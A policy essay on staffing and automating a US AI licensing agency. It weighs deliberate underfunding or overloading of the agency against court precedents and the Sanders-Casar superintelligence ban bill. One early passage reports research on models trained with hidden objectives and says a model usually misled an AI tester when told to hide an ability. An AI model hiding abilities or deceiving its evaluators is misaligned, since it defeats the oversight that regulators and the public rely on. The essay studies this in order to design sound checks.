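Computers already run most evaluations once people have written the tasks. In 2025, researchers also used AI systems to write and grade the tests. With Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model then plays the user and simulates the tested model's tools, while another scores the resulting conversations for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 such situations, which would have taken people far longer by hand.

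AI graders can be fairly accurate when people tell them exactly what to look for. In OpenAI's PaperBench, AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to split the grading into 8,316 small decisions. The best AI grader scored 0.83 against human experts on a scale that penalises both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, where 1 is perfect. It cost about $66 per paper, while an expert needed many hours to grade one. But people first had to write the grading criteria, which was slow.

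Finding an unknown problem is much harder. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it, and three succeeded. Anthropic later gave a similar task to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%. The three successful teams had more information than the agent, so the comparison isn't exact, and newer agents may do much better.

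In a licensing review, people would still have to decide which dangers to test for, whether a simulated attack resembles a real one, and how much risk is acceptable. If AI systems do a share *p* of the original work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the agency's throughput rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI systems could do 60% of the work ten times as fast, the agency could finish about 2.2 times as many reviews, and the three teams in the queueing example could handle 52 a year instead of 24. Even if the automated part took no time, throughput would be only 2.5 times as high. That would still eliminate most of the queue in the examples, provided evaluators didn't need the time they saved for harder tests. They probably would need some of it, because each generation of models takes longer to test properly.

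The more worrying problem is that the AI system doing the testing may have the same blind spots as the model under review. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

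Suppose a human team and an AI tester would each miss a danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If an agency replaces the human team with a second AI tester that always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance that both miss the danger rises to 20%, the same as with one AI tester.

A capable model might also mislead an AI tester, as GPT-6 Astra usually managed to do when OpenAI told it to hide an ability. A licensing agency should therefore be reluctant to approve a model only because another model found nothing wrong. It could use AI testers from different developers, plant known problems to see how many they catch, and have people examine a random sample of results. These checks would take up some of the time that automation saved.

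### Which remedies keep reviews thorough

User fees are the best-supported way to raise throughput. After it began charging fees, the FDA hired many more reviewers and approved drugs faster, and the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons barely rose over the longer comparison period. An AI agency should raise most of the money from annual charges and avoid tying fees to strict deadlines, but it would still need several years to hire and train people.

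Automation could help sooner, particularly with running tests and grading answers against clear criteria. Experiments provide reasonable evidence that it can do this work without much loss of accuracy, but not yet that it can replace people in searching for unfamiliar dangers.

Private verifiers are the riskiest way to add capacity if developers choose and pay them. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think that an agency could prevent much of the leniency this arrangement encourages by assigning and paying the verifiers itself. Europe's experience suggests that a supply of private verifiers would take years to build up. A new licensing agency would therefore probably be short of evaluators when it opened, even if Congress adopted all three remedies.

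## Underfunding or overloading a licensing agency on purpose

Someone who wanted to slow AI down might try to keep a new licensing agency short of evaluators. Congress could give the agency too little money to review the applications it received, or outsiders could load it with other work. New models would then wait longer for approval, though nobody had openly voted for the delay.

The strategy is hypothetical for AI, since the United States has no AI licensing agency. It also differs from what advocates of slower AI have publicly requested. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a declared pause, followed by reviews at a new federal department. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), a widely read essay on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace listed nuclear power and human cloning among the technologies that societies had held back, as evidence that slowing AI was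 possible. Her argument doesn't depend on weakening a regulator.

CAISI can't make a developer wait, so underfunding it makes testing less thorough without delaying anything, and its small budget is not an early example of this strategy. The reported positions on CAISI don't suggest a plot to slow AI either. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI called in June 2026 for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, although OpenAI would be among the first companies to suffer if a future licensing agency were strict. David Sacks, the White House adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whereas under this strategy developers would wait because officials were testing too little.

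### Four approvals that Congress stopped paying for

Congress has used its control of spending several times to stop an agency from granting approvals that another law still allowed. Because it did so in public, these cases are evidence about how well a block works and how long it lasts, but not about whether anyone could keep one secret.

Federal law bars people convicted of serious crimes from owning guns but lets them apply for an exception. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) used to investigate each applicant, which took about 40 staff-years and $3.75 million annually. In 1992, after critics publicised cases of felons who had regained their guns, Congress forbade ATF to spend money on individuals' applications. Congress renewed the ban every year, so these applicants received no decision and stayed barred.

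Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer, lost his gun rights after Mexican officers found ammunition in his car. ATF returned his application to restore them without considering it. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he couldn't ask a judge to decide instead, because the law allowed appeals only against a denial and ATF hadn't denied anything. If an AI licensing law had similar wording, a developer whose application the agency never considered would have no denial to appeal.

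For about 32 years, the funding ban blocked the review of applications to restore gun rights. In March 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi took that work away from ATF, the agency whose funds the ban covered. The next month the Justice Department restored the gun rights of ten people, including the actor Mel Gibson.

Congress blocked horse slaughter in a similar way. Slaughterhouses can't sell meat that the Agriculture Department hasn't inspected, and in 2005 Congress forbade the department to pay inspectors to examine horses, starting the following March. The three remaining horse slaughterhouses offered to pay for inspections themselves, and the department agreed. State bans and a court ruling closed the plants in 2007, and Congress then forbade inspections paid for by slaughterhouses too. Congress let its ban lapse in 2011 and restored it in January 2014, before any new plant had opened. GAO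 found that exports of horses to Canada and Mexico for slaughter reached about 138,000 in 2010, so roughly as many American horses were slaughtered as before the plants closed.

To block trials of embryo editing, Congress had to do more than cut off money for the reviews. A company may normally start testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects, so a trial could have started without a review. In December 2015 Congress therefore forbade the FDA to acknowledge any application involving embryos with heritable genetic changes, and told it to treat such applications as never received. A House subcommittee dropped the ban from its draft in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The ban also covers a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Britain legalised that treatment in 2015,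 and doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births by July 2025.

The Yucca Mountain case is slightly different because Congress withheld new money without forbidding the review. The Energy Department applied to the NRC in 2008 to build a nuclear waste repository in Nevada, and the law gave the NRC three years to decide, or four with an extension. The Obama administration opposed the project. Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman, shut down the review in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding it.

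In *In re Aiken County* (2013), a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to resume reviewing the application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that the agency couldn't stop work required by law while it still had $11.1 million for it, even if it expected no more money. Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that the money was far too little to finish the review and that the order would achieve nothing useful. NRC staff used the money to complete their safety report in January 2015, but hearings on about 300 objections never resumed, and the application remained undecided.

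| Approval | Period of the block | If the agency did nothing | Challenge or way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring gun rights | 1992 to 2025 | The applicant stayed barred | Bean lost in court; the Attorney General later moved the work |
| Inspecting horsemeat | 2006 to 2011, then from 2014 | Nobody could sell the meat | Fee-paid inspection until 2007; exports |
| Trials of heritable embryo editing | From December 2015 | The trial could not start, because Congress changed the default | Brief attempt in 2019 to drop the ban |
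| Yucca Mountain waste store | From 2010 | Construction could not start | Court ordered the NRC to spend its remaining money |

In each case, Congress or the agency stopped the work almost completely, and the applicant had to wait. None of these cases shows that leaving an agency with half the reviewers it needs would have the same effect.

### When a court can order a late decision

A developer stuck in a queue could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The developer would have to show that the law required the agency to take a specific step, such as deciding the application. A judge can't order the agency to hire evaluators, and an agency ordered to decide could still deny the application.

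To decide whether an agency has delayed unreasonably, American courts usually apply the factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 appeals decision. They consider whether Congress set a timetable, how serious the harm from waiting is (with less patience when human health is at stake), and what other work the agency would have to postpone. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that officials acted improperly. This approach helps an understaffed agency. Barr Laboratories, for example, failed to get a court order moving it ahead in the FDA's queue.

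A court is more likely to order an agency to decide when the deadline is clear and there is only one applicant. An Iranian opposition group asked the State Department to remove it from the list of terrorist organisations, and the department missed its 180-day deadline by about 20 months. In June 2012 a federal appeals court gave Secretary of State Hillary Clinton four months to decide, and said it would otherwise remove the group itself. She removed it that September. A court would be much more reluctant to release an untested AI model this way, since the harm might be impossible to undo.

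Under *Aiken County*, an agency must use whatever funds it has for a required review, but no court can order it to spend money that Congress never provided. The law is less clear when Congress provides the money and the President doesn't spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts this, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid and indicated that the Act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. A president might therefore be able to underfund a licensing agency for some time without help from Congress.

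Developers would have a stronger claim if courts treated publishing a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to promptly approve a film or go to court to stop it. An AI agency under the same rule couldn't leave an application pending for a year. Courts haven't settled whether the rule would apply to a model's weights, and it would fit a licence to publish weights better than a licence to start a training run.

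### Overloading an agency with work

Underfunding an agency requires influence over its budget, but a much wider range of people can add to its workload. The exception is overloading it by requiring licences for more models, since legislators decide which models need one. Lowering the FRONTIER Act's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 training operations would bring in many weaker models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

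If the law lets developers proceed when a deadline passes, extra applications would speed up unsafe releases. In the earlier example of three teams that spend 30 days on each model, 16% of models go on sale untested when 20 arrive each year, and 38% do when 40 arrive. An AI company could exploit this by filing many minor updates shortly before submitting the model it cared about.

Mass public comments are probably the weakest method. When the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in May 2017, it received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The FCC still repealed the rules that December. An agency only has to answer the significant points in the comments, and software can group the duplicates. Comments would also mostly affect the rules for licensing, not decisions on individual models.

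Requests for records can take a lot of staff time because somebody has to read each page before releasing it. In 2022 a Texas judge ordered the FDA to release 55,000 pages a month about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency had proposed 500, and the branch responsible had ten employees. One problem with restricting such requests is that it would also affect people like these requesters, who wanted the vaccine data and weren't trying to slow the FDA. At an AI agency, records staff could handle routine files, but only evaluators could tell which details of a cyber test would help an attacker.

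Competitors also have a reason to overload an agency. Makers of brand-name drugs have often petitioned the FDA to reject or delay cheaper generics. Carrier and Minniti (2016) found that the agency denied 92% of these petitions between 2011 and 2015, but it still had to analyse them. Congress had already barred the FDA in 2007 from delaying a generic because of a petition unless public health required it. An AI company could similarly send evaluators long technical complaints about a rival's model. Some might be correct, so evaluators couldn't safely ignore them.

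Advocacy groups can overload an agency by combining petitions with lawsuits. Between 2007 and 2010, a few environmental groups asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect more than 1,200 species, compared with an earlier average of about 20 a year. Each petition started legal deadlines, and the groups could sue when the service missed them. In 2011 the service asked Congress to limit how much it could spend on petitions, because that spending was taking money from the protection of species already waiting. The groups wanted more species listed, but the number of their petitions partly hindered this.

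A small amount of extra work can cause a large delay at an agency close to capacity. In the earlier example of a three-team agency, about 5,200 hours of meetings, complaints and document requests would take as much time as two more applications and would more than double the average wait. The evaluators would learn almost nothing about the models from this work.

### Why somebody might try it

Suppose a legislator thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe but lacks the votes to override a presidential veto of a pause. If she sits on the subcommittee that writes the agency's budget, she might be able to cut one of its three teams. The other two would then fall steadily further behind. Unlike most ways of slowing a large industry, this would save the government money, about $4.5 million a year for a team of ten at IFP's cost per employee.

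She also wouldn't need an open vote on AI. The cut would be one line in a spending bill that Congress has to pass every year. The President can't veto a single line, so he would have to accept the cut or veto the whole bill and risk a shutdown. Congress may then renew the line for decades without much debate, as it has with the gun ban.

AI companies have lobbyists who read spending bills, so they would notice the cut and could ask party leaders to remove it before the vote. They might still fail, since the gun lobby is powerful too and failed for 32 years to remove the ban on reviewing felons' applications. The AI companies' success would depend largely on how many of them were waiting for a decision and how much money they were losing.

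Supporters of the strategy could also argue that it is hard to reverse quickly. Once specialists leave, money alone won't bring them back, as the FDA's unfilled jobs show. A temporary majority that favoured faster AI development might spend most of its term rebuilding the agency.

A serious weakness of this argument is that Congress can exempt applicants from review in a single sentence, while rebuilding an agency takes years. The European Union did something similar when it postponed its deadline for older medical devices. A longer queue for AI models would make it easier for companies to present an exemption as common sense. If Congress granted one, a legislator who had caused the shortage would have helped to end licensing.

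### Deception and the loss of safety work

The public takes a licence to mean that somebody competent has checked a model or is about to. Legislators who deliberately made those checks impossible would mislead the people they hoped to protect, as well as the companies. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only by staying secret. A written spending ban may have other faults, but it passes this test, whereas a budget cut meant to prevent reviews fails if its supporters hide that aim by claiming to want quick, careful ones.

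Someone who believes that AI might kill millions of people could reply that a misleading budget speech is a small wrong by comparison, and point out that AI companies also lobby in private and don't always give their real reasons. This reply has some force if the danger is certain, but much less when its size is disputed. Open argument lets other people find mistakes in a legislator's estimate of the danger. If she is wrong, a hidden slowdown could delay medicines and other benefits for years without anyone being able to correct her.

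The strategy could also make AI more dangerous. Overloaded reviewers tend to choose the decision that takes less work, so an underfunded agency might approve models after shallower tests. Under several current bills, models could be released if the agency missed a deadline. The legislator's best reply is to support only a law that makes developers wait for approval and prove their models safe. That would prevent many hasty approvals, but she would need enough votes to pass the law and enough influence to stop the President from weakening it later.

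Deliberately underfunding or overloading the agency would damage the government's knowledge of AI, even under a strict law. Evaluators who can't finish reviews, and who suspect that their superiors don't want them to, have little reason to stay in a job that pays far less than industry. A separate research institute like UK AISI could keep some of them if Congress funded it separately. But specialists are so scarce that underfunding one office without also hurting the other would be difficult.

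An approval queue would hurt new companies more than established ones. Companies could keep selling models that were already approved, while a newcomer with no approved model would have nothing to sell. The FCC's freeze on new television stations from 1948 to 1952 had this effect. About a hundred stations that already had permits could operate. Many cities had only one or two stations, which mostly chose programmes from NBC and CBS, so the smaller networks struggled to find outlets. In a similar freeze, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose sales of their newest models, so they might not welcome it, but they could survive it more easily than a start-up.

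Some companies could get round the queue. The President might exempt models for military use or ask a different agency to review them, much as Bondi moved the gun applications. Developers might also train abroad, which would help them if the licence covered only training in the United States, but not if they also needed approval to sell to Americans. The horse slaughter ban didn't stop exports, so it mostly moved the slaughter abroad. To avoid the same result, an AI rule would have to cover models trained elsewhere, and even then it couldn't prevent foreign companies from using them outside the country.

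If a plan to underfund or overload the agency became public, opponents could plausibly describe every later delay as sabotage. Evaluators who found a real danger would have a harder time convincing anyone, even if they had no part in the plan. This may be the largest drawback for people who care about AI safety, because they would need the public to believe evaluators in an emergency.

### Declared limits and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

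Legislators who want slower AI development could set a limit in law. For example, they could give the agency enough evaluators but cap its approvals at four frontier models a year. The agency would keep its staff and could test each model thoroughly, and voters would know who was responsible for the delay. Congress could raise the limit quickly if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

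A limit on the number of models might not slow progress much, because developers could save up their improvements and release them together. Four large releases a year could advance the frontier as far as seven smaller ones. A limit on each model's abilities or training compute would address this more directly, but abilities are hard to measure. Neither kind of limit would slow research inside the companies much unless it also covered training and internal use.

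The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Sanders and Casar announced it in early September 2026 and introduced it on the 23rd. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists the bills as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The act would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, this includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that could easily be modified to do so, and systems capable of disempowering humanity.

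The bill would separately pause development of less powerful advanced systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations. GPT-5 would be well above that threshold if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Casar stressed that the pause would not apply to all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as an ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons.

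After the pause, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would run a system very close to full licensing. Companies would need a federal charter, and they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, and some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

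The length of the pause would depend on how soon this department was ready. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' own summary requires only that the regulator be "up and running" with rules and a process for reviewing models. The two conditions could produce pauses of very different lengths, because hardly any large agency is ever fully staffed, while a department with a leader, rules and half its evaluators might count as up and running.

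The rules could take years even if everybody cooperated. GAO studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that agencies took about four years on average to complete them, ranging from one year to nearly 14. Congress can speed this up by letting a department issue temporary rules, but companies would probably challenge them in court. The FCC's television freeze was supposed to last about six months but lasted three and a half years, partly because the technical questions were harder than expected. At the recent pace of progress, a two-year pause in all development would mean about 28 fewer points on Epoch AI's index.

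Blocking a secretary for the AI department proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill would keep AI companies waiting for approvals, so they would probably lobby hard for a quick confirmation and a generous budget. Obstruction had the opposite effect at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where it favoured the regulated companies. After Congress created the bureau in 2010, 44 Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless the law changed. Without a director, the bureau couldn't use its new powers over payday lenders and similar businesses.

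Supporters of a longer pause would have the opposite temptation. A senator could vote openly for the bill and its pause, then extend the pause covertly, as described above, by opposing the department's nominees, budget or rules. The sponsors have not proposed this, but the incentive would exist whatever they intended. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the department as a way to make development safe, with clear rules and model reviews.

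Congress could reduce this risk by naming an official to certify that the department was ready, defining readiness as a minimum number of evaluators, and requiring a new vote to extend the pause beyond a fixed date. A fixed date would create a different risk, since companies would then benefit if the department wasn't ready in time. Congress could avoid giving either side such an easy advantage by ending the pause for each model as soon as the department had reviewed it.

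Inaction would also prolong a halt under other proposals. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI, so a divided Congress could extend the moratorium by doing nothing. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing better versions of themselves) until several federal safeguards exist.

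*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the Ban Act faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when introduced, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people objected to an American pause without an international agreement. The Democratic victories in November improved the bill's prospects somewhat, but its supporters would have to reintroduce it when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Trump could still veto it.

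### When the strategy would slow AI

Deliberate underfunding would slow the frontier only if the agency became too small to review the few models that matter most. If the agency could identify in advance the seven or so models that set records each year, and reviewed nothing else, each would wait about 11 days on average with two teams and about 320 days with one. So a legislator who cut an agency from four teams to two might annoy many companies but barely delay the best models. Delaying those models substantially would require cutting the agency almost to nothing, which would be hard to pass off as an ordinary saving.

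The law would also have to make developers wait for approval, and evaluators would have to avoid rushing approvals to clear the queue. The licence would need to cover training or internal use too, because a queue for public release alone would mainly affect customers.

Finally, the block would last only if nobody could supply the missing capacity or remove the requirement. Companies would offer to pay for reviews, as the slaughterhouses did. The President might move the work to the NSA, and Congress might exempt American developers after a Chinese company released a better model. The gun ban lasted because few politicians wanted to help the people waiting. AI developers have many more political allies, so a similar block on frontier models would probably need strong and lasting public support for slower AI. With that much support, its backers could try to pass an explicit limit instead and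 keep the evaluators.
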